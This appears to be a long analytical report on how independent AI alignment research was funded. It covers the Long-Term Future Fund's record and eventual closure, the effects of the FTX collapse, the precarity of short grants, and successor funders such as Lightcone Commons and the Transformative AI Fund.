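Gleave openly acknowledged that some grants made little difference. He expected that the LTFF's support for PhD students had most often "merely accelerated their entry" without changing their long-run careers, because good students could usually find other funding. Helping someone start a year earlier is still useful, but much less so than enabling a whole career that would not otherwise have happened.

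Credit is even harder to assign when several funders support the same work. The LTFF and MIRI, for example, each paid half of Kosoy's stipend. If she needed both halves to continue, the research depended on each funder, and crediting each with all of it counts the research twice. If either funder would have paid the whole stipend without the other, neither made a difference on its own, so their individual effects add up to zero.

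Sempere mentioned one solution, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit by averaging what each funder adds over every possible order of arrival. If Kosoy needed both halves, the second funder to arrive adds everything, and if either would have paid in full, the first does. In both cases each funder gets half the credit, and the shares add up to the right total. This is a fair way to split the credit for past work, but it doesn't show what a donor's next dollar will change, because that depends on what the other funder would do.

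The natural comparison is with rejected applicants, but the fund has published no study of what happened to them. If 40% of funded researchers were still working on alignment five years later, but so were 38% of similar people without grants, the grants probably had little effect on whether people stayed in the field.

Some successful applicants are missing from the public record too. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, about 16% of the total, asked that their grants not be reported publicly. They received $1.41 million, or 11% of the money. Sensitive projects may have done better or worse than the rest, so we can't assume that the published grants represent them.

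### One success in a hundred

Good grantmaking can have a low success rate. Consider a hypothetical fund that spends $4 million on 100 grants of $40,000 each, close to the LTFF's average. Suppose 79 grants achieve nothing, 20 are worth what they cost, and one is worth $10 million, where a result's worth is what a well-informed donor would have paid for it. The total is $10.8 million, or $2.70 for every dollar spent. Without the one large success, it would be 20 cents for every dollar.

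A more cautious fund with the same budget might make 80 grants that succeed, each worth $45,000, and 20 that achieve nothing. It would return only $3.6 million, or 90 cents per dollar, despite succeeding almost four times as often. A table like Sempere's would make the cautious fund look much better.

Sempere found the fund's success rate disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was the opposite, that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. A fund that chooses grants badly will also fail often, and Sempere was wary of treating failure as good news, because that makes sense only if the risky grants include some very large successes.

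The result also depends on how much credit a fund deserves for its successes. If the first fund caused only a fifth of its $10 million success, the portfolio is worth $2.8 million and loses money. To break even, the fund must deserve at least 32% of the credit for that grant. Misjudging Apollo or MATS could therefore change the result more than misjudging dozens of ordinary stipends.

A donor who looks at 20 grants learns very little about how often large successes happen. If each grant independently has a chance p of a large success, the chance of seeing none in n grants is (1 − p)ⁿ.

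| True rate of large successes | None in 20 grants | None in 100 grants | None in 820 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

If one grant in 100 is a large success, the imaginary fund does very well. If the rate is one in 1,000, with everything else the same, it can expect to get back only $1.8 million of its $4 million. But at either rate, the fund will usually have no large success in its first 20 grants. A donor who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after 20 grants without a large success, put the chance of the lower rate at about 55%. Rejecting a rate of one in 100 at the usual 5% level would take 299 grants in a row without a large success.

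One large success in 20 grants is more informative, and should make the same donor about 90% confident in the higher rate. But this holds only if the donor chose the 20 grants before knowing the results. Donors usually hear about a fund because something it supported became famous. Even if ten funds all have the lower rate, there is an 18% chance that at least one has a large success in its first 20 grants.

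The LTFF made 820 grants, so we should expect about eight large successes at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower. We could therefore tell from its full record whether it was a very good fund or a poor one, if people agreed on what counts as a large success and how much of each success the fund caused.

### Bad luck or a bad bet?

In May 2026, Dan Braun, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote a short note in *Dan Braun's Shortform* thanking people whose ambitious safety research had not worked out. He wrote that jobs and funding are "biased against research ambition". He wanted to celebrate these researchers even if others could see at the time that the work would lead nowhere, unless it was likely to do active harm.

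Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that he would rather hear which directions Braun thought had been worth trying, given what people knew at the start. Shlegeris was glad the Alignment Research Center had done its theoretical work. But he thought research into the inner workings of neural networks had probably been bad for AI safety, because its researchers could have done something more useful, and that seeming ambitious had made the research worse. He could not think of an ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more, and thought LessWrong's readers were too credulous about new ones.

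Braun gave examples of ambitious work that he thought was or had been a good bet, including some research on neural networks' inner workings, deep learning theory, agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. He conceded that all of these had some funding, but complained that Byrnes, for instance, could probably earn more than ten times as much doing less ambitious work at an AI company, and that funders find it hard to assess proposals without short-term milestones.

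Shlegeris agreed that jobs pull people away from ambitious research, because many jobs are at companies that want help with current problems, but he didn't really agree about funding. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving partly supported him, counting about $40 million in the past year for technical research that uses mathematics to seek stronger safety guarantees. The grantmaker said this did not settle the matter and that Coefficient wanted to spend more. Another commenter thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate such proposals, and that most of them had strong opinions and favourite directions.

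Braun and Shlegeris were partly answering different questions. We can admire someone for giving up a large salary to test an idea and still think a funder should have refused to fund it. A funder has to decide whether the idea is a good bet when the researcher applies. Failure alone doesn't show that it was a bad bet, since most good bets of this kind also fail.

Judgments of whether a bet paid off also depend on the reviewer's opinion of the research. Zhang valued the work on sparse autoencoders highly, while Shlegeris thinks the wider field it belongs to was probably a mistake. A reviewer who agreed with Zhang could record a large success where one who agreed with Shlegeris would record a loss, even if they agreed on every fact about what the grantees had done.

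### A study that would tell more

A better test would use the Long-Term Future Fund's application scores. Applications with average scores just above the funding threshold were probably similar to those just below it, but only the first group received money. Researchers could follow both groups of applicants for five years and compare their work, jobs and other funding. The fund evidently knew which applications were close to the threshold, because it published a fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected.

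The fund also raised its threshold in late 2022, and estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. Researchers could compare those grantees with later applicants who had similar scores but were turned down. The comparison would be imperfect because FTX collapsed at about the same time, leaving applicants with fewer other sources of funding. A future fund could avoid this problem by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery, and would lose little by doing so if it could not tell which of them were better.

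The reviewers who rate the results should not know who received a grant. They should also hold different opinions about theory and publish their ratings separately, so that readers can see whether a result depends on sharing Braun's outlook or Shlegeris's. Applicants would have to report any other funding they had received, since a rejected researcher who found another funder would make the grant look less important than it was.

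If 30% of funded applicants and 20% of rejected ones were still doing useful alignment research after five years, such a study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fund seriously considered only about 650 applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and most were not close to the threshold. The study would therefore have to combine applications from several years or several funders.

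It would also miss the grants that matter most to a hits-based funder. Large successes are rare, and the applicants behind them may have scored well above the threshold, leaving no similar rejected applicants to compare them with. To assess these grants, managers could write down a forecast before paying, such as a 3% chance that the grantee will found an organisation that AI companies rely on. After several hundred grants, donors could check whether such things happened about as often as the managers expected. That would show whether the managers understood the risks, but not how many of the successes would have happened without the money.

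## How secure was the money, and what did short grants do to researchers?

Although there were several small funders, they drew on much of the same money. Jaan Tallinn paid for most of what SFF and Lightspeed Grants gave away, and he also donated to the LTFF, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. FTX, a third major source of money, collapsed within days in November 2022. Researchers living on grants of three to twelve months felt such changes quickly, sometimes while they were applying for their next grant.

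### Many funders, few donors

SFF started with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks. SFF says that money had come from Tallinn. He was also the only funder in the round described in SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022). A year later the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, also funded grants, but its listed grants came to only about $1.5 million of the $21.29 million total.

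Tallinn's money also reached researchers through the LTFF. Bergal and colleagues reported that in 2021 the fund received $675,000 from him through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), equal to more than two-thirds of the $982,469 in grants covered by the same report. In the second half of 2023 he gave it about $762,000 more, $564,000 through SFF and $198,000 through Lightspeed. SFF announced these gifts alongside others from Tallinn to MATS, PIBBSS, Timaeus and FAR AI. A researcher whom the LTFF had refused might well have tried one of those organisations next, which Tallinn also funded.

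But an applicant refused by one of these funders could still get money from another, because Tallinn let different people choose. SFF and Lightspeed ran their 2023 rounds at the same time with separate groups of recommenders. Lightspeed could also pay individuals, and its grants included $100,400 for one person's research on agent foundations. SFF took Lightspeed's decisions into account to avoid over-funding anyone who had applied to both, but a rejection from Lightspeed did not hurt an applicant's chances at SFF.

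The danger was that the donor might stop giving. Suppose four funders each have a 10% chance of closing in a given year. If they rely on four unconnected donors, the chance that all four close is one in 10,000. If they all rely on the same donor, it could be as high as one in ten. An applicant would have four chances to persuade a funder in either case, and might not notice the difference until the funding ended.

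Open Philanthropy's share of the field was larger still. A commenter from FAR AI on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) thought that most people's funding came from it directly or indirectly. The commenter praised Open Philanthropy for trying to limit the harm, for example by giving organisations a final grant when it stopped supporting them, but still considered this dependence unhealthy. Another commenter believed that Open Philanthropy had historically supplied two-thirds of the LTFF's money, though the LTFF's own figure was about 40%.

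### The boom and the collapse of FTX

In 2022 money for alignment seemed almost unlimited. The LTFF paid out about $12 million that year, roughly a third of what it gave in its history. *My emotional reaction to the current funding situation* describes people filling a whiteboard with ideas for spending the "effectively-infinite" sum they could ask for. Its writer, who had begun calling themselves an independent alignment researcher, was living on a canal boat in Oxford when they learned by email that the first part of their funding was on its way.

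The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they said there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

Some grantees had already made plans that depended on that money. The Deep Dive, relying on Reuters, reported that a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge had to drop out. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, Elizabeth mentions an acquaintance who had quit a job and moved to another country expecting the money to continue, and then had to pay to move back.

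Other funders were slow to replace the lost grants, partly because they had become more cautious. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy announced that it was pausing most of its longtermist grantmaking, though it would still consider urgent requests, especially small ones. It then invited applications from FTX grantees who had not received their money or wanted to set it aside for creditors. It spent $753,162 in total on helping individual grantees change career plans. Through the same call, it gave $350,000 over three years for research by Tom Goldstein, a professor at the University of Maryland. The two sums paid for different things, but Goldstein also got several years of secure funding, which independent researchers rarely had.

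Tallinn responded by doubling the budgets for Speculation Grants, SFF's quick grants. A commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation (rapid) grant budgets* believed the increase only brought forward money from the next main round. Another pointed out that it was unlikely to help most individuals, since SFF still required them to have a host charity.

### Claims for repayment

Grantees who had already received their money worried instead that FTX's bankruptcy estate might demand it back. Under American law, an estate can most easily reclaim payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, but it can also try to reclaim those made up to two years before. FTX's estate had two years to file such claims.

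Elizabeth received two FTX grants totaling $33,000 in the summer of 2022, mainly to find and train research analysts, and had spent all but about a fifth. FTX told her she did not need to pay tax on the money, which she later saw as the clearest warning sign she had ignored. She could drop the project at once because she was a freelancer with savings. After the legal deadline passed, she tried for months to return the remainder to the estate, got no reply, and planned to give it to a food charity. She thought grantees should give up money they had not yet spent or earned, but that the costs of having relied on a grant count as spent.

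FTX's lawyers identified more than 1,200 charitable donations. By May 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, which Molly wrote on behalf of Open Philanthropy's legal team. The lawyers had started with the largest recipients and thought the smallest were not worth pursuing, but Molly knew of many people and groups with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

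The American deadline for these claims passed in November 2024. A commenter on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* had a small grant in New Zealand, where the limit is six years, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would pursue it. For most individuals, the claims therefore came to nothing after two years of uncertainty.

### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

One commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* argued that FTX's low bar for funding had also drawn many newcomers into the field, including some good ones who lacked connections or wrote poor applications. After FTX collapsed, these newcomers competed for the remaining money. John Wentworth, who wrote the post, had heard for years that grantmakers had more money than promising people to spend it on. By July 2023 he thought this had reversed, and he had heard that the LTFF, which was paying for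 his research, could no longer afford every grant it wanted to make.

At the end of August, Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch (2023), and Caleb Parikh, writing publicly for the fund, estimated that the LTFF needed $6.2 million for the next six months, including $200,000 for running costs. They expected about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had promised $2 for every dollar from individuals, up to $3.5 million, so the expected donations would bring the total to $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million. Closing the gap would take another $2 million from individuals, because only about half of that would be matched before Open Philanthropy reached its limit.

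The match had replaced Open Philanthropy's fixed grants. EA Funds hoped the change would make small projects less reliant on one funder and more willing to disagree with it. In the short run, though, it made the LTFF's income less predictable, because each dollar a donor decided not to give now cost the fund three dollars instead of one.

The Long-Term Future Fund had no large reserve to cover a drop in donations. It evened out its spending over months but generally not over years, partly because donors had complained about funds that were slow to spend. Instead, it raised its bar for grants when donations fell and lowered it when they rose. This got money to projects quickly, but it made applicants' chances depend on how much the fund had raised that year.

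The fund illustrated its thresholds with hypothetical grants, which also showed what it would pay for at different budgets. Each row below shows a grant it would probably not have made with the budget in the row above.

| Budget for six months | Score needed | Example of an added grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not published | $40,000 for four months of a senior contractor's work at a leading safety institution |
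| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for someone with a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new way of studying models' inner workings |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to help a senior researcher test models for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $11,000 for people to judge models' answers in a study of training methods |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research for six months |

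When the fund published these examples, its reserves and firm promises came to roughly $1 million.

Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a top university who wants 6 to 12 months of funding for independent research. The applicant might have a fairly prominent researcher as a mentor who is excited about the project, while the fund's managers are not. Zhang thought the median application of this kind scored just above 2.0 and a little below 2.5. The fund would therefore have accepted the same proposal before November 2022 and rejected it afterwards. Many independent researchers could have learned very little about their ability from being refused funding in 2023.

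After evaluating a batch of AI safety applications, Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford. By 13 September, new donations and matching funds had brought in about $3.3 million, enough to spend $550,000 a month, a little over half the target. Zhang no longer considered the fund severely short of money.

People who wanted to continue existing work could still fall close to the funding cutoff. In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund listed a $25,000 request to continue research on a language model that plays chess as an example of a promising proposal it had turned down. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, from the same fund in 2024, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research among its borderline cases.

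### Living from one grant to the next

Most evidence about working on small grants comes from individual researchers' first-hand accounts. John Wentworth's is among the most positive. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he wrote that he was 29, would make about $90,000 that year, and set his own research agenda. Each grant application took about a day, and funders usually answered within a month. But Wentworth was one of the best-regarded independent researchers in the field, and he wrote when funding was plentiful.

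The LTFF took nearly two months to reply on average, so a less well-known researcher with a six-month grant who wanted to hear back before the money ran out had to apply again after about four months, with four months of results to show. This favours projects that produce something early. Joe Collman had already received three grants when Adam Gleave warned that he would give more weight to concrete output next time, but a newcomer could easily conclude that it was safer to pick a smaller question from the start.

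Repeated applications also add up to a large risk of losing funding. Suppose a good researcher has an 80% chance of getting each renewal. Someone on six-month grants needs five renewals to work for three years, and has only a 33% chance of getting them all. Someone on one-year grants needs two and has a 64% chance.

The LTFF said in 2023 that it generally gave rejected applicants no feedback and gave successful ones much less than it would have liked. The head of AI Safety Support, a group that helped newcomers to the field, wrote that dealing with EA Funds was "a significant part of my decision" to close the group. Parikh apologised and asked for details. In 2021 the LTFF had given JJ Hepburn $25,000 to keep advising newcomers through the same group while its future was unclear. Without the grant, he would probably have needed a day job.

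One small organiser suggested that the fund offer worthy applicants part of their budget, because even 30% would be better than a rejection. Parikh said the fund did adjust budgets, but worried that grantees would feel unable to turn down a bad deal from a funder with power over them.

Independent research is also a form of self-employment. Grantees have to set aside money for tax, arrange insurance and a pension, and cope with gaps in income. Many work visas depend on an employer, so a stipend may not help someone who wants to move closer to other researchers. *Grantees* describes a friend's suggestion of living on grants as "somewhat insane, albeit enticing". It suggests that a one-year grant might suit someone straight out of university, but that it is hard to see how anyone in mid-career could raise a family on one.

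Some people gave up trying to become alignment researchers. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes one such attempt, which lasted four years. With Paul Christiano's support, the writer had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. The writer called funding the main requirement, because it makes everything else possible, and blamed nobody else for the outcome.

We don't have a good survey of grant-funded alignment researchers. A comment on Halle's forum page cites a survey of about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Many of them presumably had ordinary jobs rather than grants, and people who are struggling may be more likely to answer such a survey. The survey doesn't show whether short grants make burnout more common.

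### Should newcomers work alone?

Independence appeals most to people who already know what they want to study. *My Trial Period as an Independent Alignment Researcher* describes two months of trying different parts of the field, with a week or two on an open problem in each. The writer loved choosing the most interesting or important question each day, a freedom that many academics can hope for only after tenure or retirement.

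One commenter on Wentworth's post about funding argued that the average researcher, not the best, decides which ideas succeed in a field. If most people in a field do useless work, they will reward the wrong things, and anyone doing useful work will have to disguise it to get paid. The commenter thought alignment was especially vulnerable because it has no reliable test of progress, whereas cancer research at least has clinical trials. On this view, some researchers need to stay outside large institutions so that they can ignore bad standards.

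Others replied that machine learning is a huge field that receives a lot of public money and still makes progress. Universities support plenty of specialised, long-term research that politicians don't understand. One person added that leaving academia did not free researchers from poor judgment, because AI safety funders also mostly judged applicants by superficial signs.

Working alone also carries personal risks, which the LTFF's managers considered when they paid $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford. Zhang and colleagues explain that the managers compared him with typical graduates of the MATS training programme who wanted to continue their research. They thought these risks were lower for a master's student than for an independent researcher because universities offer more social support and better safeguards for mental health. They also recognised that Mukobi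 might get less mentoring on alignment. He later produced several publications and won places on four of the six PhD programmes he applied to.

The fund listed the effect on careers among the reasons not to donate to it. It said small grants might sustain "a culture and community of grantseekers" who would do more good in technology companies, policy or academia. But independent work can also lead to a job. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had paid to study sparse autoencoders.

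The case for working alone is therefore much stronger for an experienced theorist with an unfashionable question than for a beginner. A beginner needs someone to point out mistakes, and six months of freedom is less useful if the researcher spends the last two worrying about what comes next. But beginners did not always have a choice. A commenter on Wentworth's post thought most professors were already supervising as many people as they could, since otherwise they would have admitted more students.

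### Attempts to make the work more secure

Host organisations solved the administrative problems. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, received a $121,575 grant on Robert Miles's behalf for videos and other outreach, and FAR AI administered the grant for rewriting the research on steering language models. But a host doesn't necessarily provide a supervisor, and it can have money troubles too. BERI, which hosts several projects, returned all its FTX money in a settlement.

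Some grants paid researchers to work with a particular collaborator. In 2021 the LTFF paid James Bernardi $28,320 to work for eight months with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. Bernardi took over from David Reber, who had stopped working with Cohen after receiving the fund's support for the same project. The arrangement gave both men someone to talk to about the research, but it depended on one working relationship.

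Shared offices let independent researchers work around other people without taking a job. Lightcone Infrastructure ran one in Berkeley until March 2023.

Fellowships such as MATS and PIBBSS provided mentors and colleagues for a few months but no position afterwards, so many participants went back to the same funders. During the 2023 funding shortage, Oliver Habryka said that a large number of MATS participants were asking the LTFF for money to continue research they had begun there. He found these applications better than usual and very urgent.

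The LTFF sometimes supported researchers through gaps in their funding. For example, it gave Thomas Moynihan $27,819 for six months' work on a book about the history of longtermist ideas while he waited for another funder's grant to arrive. Longer grants would prevent more of these gaps, and the fund gave a few established people one or two years of support. But a fund that knows its income only six months ahead can't safely promise many people three years, and money committed to long grants isn't available for newcomers.

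More donors would make it easier for a fund to commit money for longer. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, has 15 partners, including government bodies, charities and AI companies. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the total, so losing it would do less damage than losing Open Philanthropy would have done to the LTFF in 2022. But a fund with 15 donors may still have only one selection process, and a theorist it turns down needs another funder with different judges.

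## Why did the Long-Term Future Fund close, and who makes such grants now?

In August 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to step down together and close the fund, which still had about $3.7 million to give away. They thought donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants, so they did not want to hand the fund's name to a new team. Theorists who work alone lost one of the few funders that accepted applications from individuals at any time.

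### Parikh's reasons

Caleb Parikh, the fund's head, gave several reasons in the EA Funds announcement, and stressed that other managers might disagree with some of them. The first was that the fund was no longer so unusual, because other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical AI safety, policy, career changes and training. BlueDot Impact, for instance, which runs AI safety courses, began making quick grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. This is more reassuring for a graduate who wants three months to retrain than for someone who wants a year to work on an unfashionable theory, because a funder can run a large technical programme without supporting that kind of work.

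The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Parikh gave Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons as an example. Some of the managers still planned to make grants part-time, at Lightcone Commons or through the ARM Fund.

Parikh's third reason was that full-time grantmakers rarely understand a field deeply enough to back a promising idea that other people overlook or consider "low status", because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical research. They also find it hard to change direction, partly because of their past commitments to people in the field. Yet he thought small grants benefit greatly from full-time staff, who can get through many applications and work closely with the people who handle payments.

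The LTFF had the opposite problem. Its part-time managers were chosen for their work in the field but had too little time. Both arrangements are bad for conceptual research, because evaluating it takes deep knowledge and a lot of time.

Parikh doubted that a shortage of evaluators' hours was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought it more important for people in AI safety to notice considerations that others underrate and act on them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts more weight on the shortage, warning that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. The guide discloses that its author used to work for Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because more staff could process many routine requests for retraining money but wouldn't necessarily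 recognise a good theory of agency.

### How a charity's caution affected grants to individuals

The LTFF was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), so CEA took on the legal risk of its grants. Parikh said most of them caused no difficulty. But a meaningful share of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex, including grants to individuals and companies and for work close to policy and advocacy. Others could have damaged the reputation of CEA or of effective altruism as a whole.

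Grants to individual researchers can worry a charity's lawyers too, though the reasons are less obvious than for grants to companies or political campaigns. A charity can spend money only on its charitable purposes. Another charity receiving a grant has the same duty, and usually has a board and published accounts. When the grant goes to one person, the funder must make sure that the work will benefit the public and that the money isn't a private gift. It may also have to deal with tax rules in the recipient's country and check later how the person spent the money.

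These checks take up a larger share of a small grant. If they take 20 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, they cost $1,000, which is 10% of a $10,000 stipend but 0.1% of a $1 million grant to an institute. The checks can also be harder for conceptual research, because a plan to think about what it means for a system to have a goal may not include any product or publication.

The fund had faced this problem in 2021 with John Wentworth's open-ended grant. Five years later, Parikh complained that unusual grants took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk. He had found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities".

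This kind of caution is hard to detect from outside, because no score or acceptance rate will show that a manager stopped considering a type of grant or never encouraged someone to apply. Parikh did not say how many grants the fund lost this way, or how many of them would have gone to researchers working alone. So we know individuals were among those affected, but not whether theorists were affected more than others.

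Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable for an organisation in its position, but he did not want to work under it. The fund that replaced the LTFF has the same host, and individuals remain eligible. Parikh understood that EA Funds and CEA were improving their procedures to make unusual grants easier.

### The last $3.7 million

The managers kept control of $2.8 million, about three-quarters of the remaining money. They planned to spend most of it through Lightcone Commons and the rest on people who had already applied to the LTFF. Habryka's launch announcement listed about $2 million from the LTFF, which would leave roughly $800,000 for those applicants. The other quarter, about $900,000, went to the new Transformative AI Fund so it could start making grants before raising its own money.

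At the LTFF's average grant size, the managers' share would pay for about 67 grants and the new fund's share for about 21. Applicants who had agreed to let the LTFF share their proposals did not have to apply again, because the fund sent almost all of those applications to Lightcone Commons. Its managers could also pass promising ones to the new fund, including some they had decided not to fund themselves.

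### What the Transformative AI Fund offers a lone theorist

The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement for the LTFF. Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new ideas can apply at any time, without an introduction. Grants will usually be under $150,000 and rarely over $300,000. The fund focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time and is hiring a colleague. Parikh is an adviser.

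The fund has promised quick replies, but it did not set a target response time at launch because it wanted to be sure it could meet one. It also plans to publish quarterly reports, with the first due by the end of 2026.

Theorists are eligible, but the founders' case for the fund is mostly about organisations. They expect far more money to reach AI safety than existing groups can use, so they argue that someone must start new groups, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. A successful founder might be able to use $5 million a few years later, while a successful theorist may still need only $50,000 a year, so this argument gives the fund little reason to choose the theorist. Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to launch ambitious initiatives, so the two funders may favour similar applicants.

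But some founders, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, start out doing research alone, and a fund that asked only for business plans might have missed him. The Transformative AI Fund also expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. This could help a young theorist who might later lead a group, but it offers less to someone like Vanessa Kosoy, who mainly needs several more years to prove theorems.

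The seed money is also small. It would cover one-year stipends of $50,000 for 18 people if the fund gave nothing to organisations.

### Lightcone Commons' first round

Lightcone Commons was aiming for a much larger sum, between $15 million and $25 million, in its first round. Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, gave this tentative list of funders.

| Funder | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
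| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | $3 million or more |
| A second anonymous donor | $2 million or more |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| ARM Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

The list adds up to about $24.3 million, of which Tallinn and Moskovitz account for more than 60%. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, the others would have contributed about $9.3 million, just short of the $10 million that Tallinn required. If nobody had made up the difference, the round could have lost $15 million in total. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

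The confirmed evaluators were Habryka, Parikh, Zvi Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, and the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, agreed to join later. Habryka also hoped to recruit others who had not agreed to take part, including Richard Ngo and Eric Neyman, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center.

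New evaluators should expect to work at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 each quarter, compared with about 30 for an SFF round. Because applications and evaluators carry over from one round to the next, an evaluator who spends ten hours on a difficult theory can use that knowledge again three months later.

The platform also suits individuals better than SFF, which requires them to find a host charity before they apply. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, its staff decide whether a person's work counts as charitable and, if it does, act as the fiscal sponsor. If it doesn't, funders who aren't restricted to charitable grants can still fund it. A separate company signs the grant contract when the recipient is not an American charity. This arrangement deals with much of the legal trouble that Parikh described at CEA, though Habryka can still refuse to handle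 a particular grant.

People in Russia and India probably won't be able to receive money. A reader in India suggested that Lightcone pay researchers there for services instead of giving them charitable grants. Habryka thought this might be easier and promised to look into it, but the application page still listed both countries as a problem in November.

Lightcone's initial ratings may also put theorists at a disadvantage. Its staff read every application when it arrives and rate it from one to five stars. One reader asked whether the staff would in effect steer the money by deciding what looked impactful before the evaluators saw it. A low rating does not exclude anyone, but an evaluator choosing among several hundred proposals might easily skip a two-star essay on decision theory. The ratings would do less harm if someone who knew the subject rated the theoretical proposals.

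Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and the platform planned to announce its recommendations by 23 October. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says the grants were decided by mid-November and refers readers to a report on what the round funded. The launch terms show only that theorists could apply, so the number who received money would have to be checked in that report.

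Habryka hoped later rounds would be faster, running monthly from early 2027 with decisions in two to three weeks on average. That would be quicker than the LTFF's median of 29 days in its busiest period, and far quicker than SFF.

### SFF's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) continued its own grant rounds alongside the new platform, again with Tallinn's money. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* scheduled the results of the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks for September 2026 and the remaining results for the autumn.

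The planned budgets for those three tracks total $14 million to $28 million. If plainly conceptual research received the same 5% share as in 2025, it would get $0.7 million to $1.4 million, less than the $1.7 million it received that year. But Tallinn far exceeded one track's planned budget in 2025, so the plan is a poor predictor of the final amount.

Mowshowitz's account of the round suggests that good applicants were not scarce. He found the opportunities much better than in earlier years, and would have been happy to see his choices receive far more money than the round had. In such a round, the money can run out before it reaches a theorist's proposal that a recommender likes.

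### Conflicts of interest at the new platform

Lightcone Commons normally charges funders a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. Habryka ran the platform and had been an LTFF fund manager, so the fee could have looked like the LTFF paying one of its own people. Lightcone therefore waived it on the LTFF's $2 million contribution, which saved about $100,000, enough for two more grants of the LTFF's average size.

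A reader of the closure announcement welcomed the waiver but said that fees were a smaller problem than personal relationships. The field is so small that many grants would probably go to the grantmakers' friends and former colleagues, which could bias their decisions. The reader thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

An outsider such as Moskovitz can protect himself by giving less money to evaluators who seem biased. That protection is much weaker for the LTFF's money, because Parikh and Habryka were evaluators and the LTFF's managers also made the final decision on how to use it. Parikh had a similar double role at the ARM Fund, which he ran. Donors had given to the LTFF because they trusted its managers, so they got the decision-makers they wanted, but they lacked an independent check.

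Lightcone also hosted the 2025 SFF grants to the theorists Wentworth and David Lorell. If either applies to Lightcone Commons, Lightcone staff may be rating and processing an application from someone whose grants they already administer. Habryka also chooses all the evaluators, except those whom funders bring with them.

None of this shows that any grant was bad. People who know Wentworth's work well are also the most likely to notice if it stops making progress. But outsiders can't easily see how evaluators handle these relationships. Other evaluators and participating funders can see each evaluator's list of priorities by default, but applicants can't read evaluations of their own proposals. Someone who donated $500 to the LTFF is also excluded, because Habryka wants funders likely to give at least $50,000 in the coming round.

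The simplest improvement would be to disclose close relationships next to each grant, as the LTFF sometimes did. The platform could also ask for a second opinion on difficult theoretical proposals from someone who is not a friend or colleague of the applicant. Getting a second opinion would take time, but the best-informed evaluator would not have to withdraw.

### Money from AI companies

Donors may soon need evaluators for far more money. Anthropic went public in November 2026. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Before the sale, Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's 5% pledge would be worth around $100 billion if investors valued the company at $2 trillion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants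 will reshape global philanthropy*, predicted that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create the world's largest charitable organisations.

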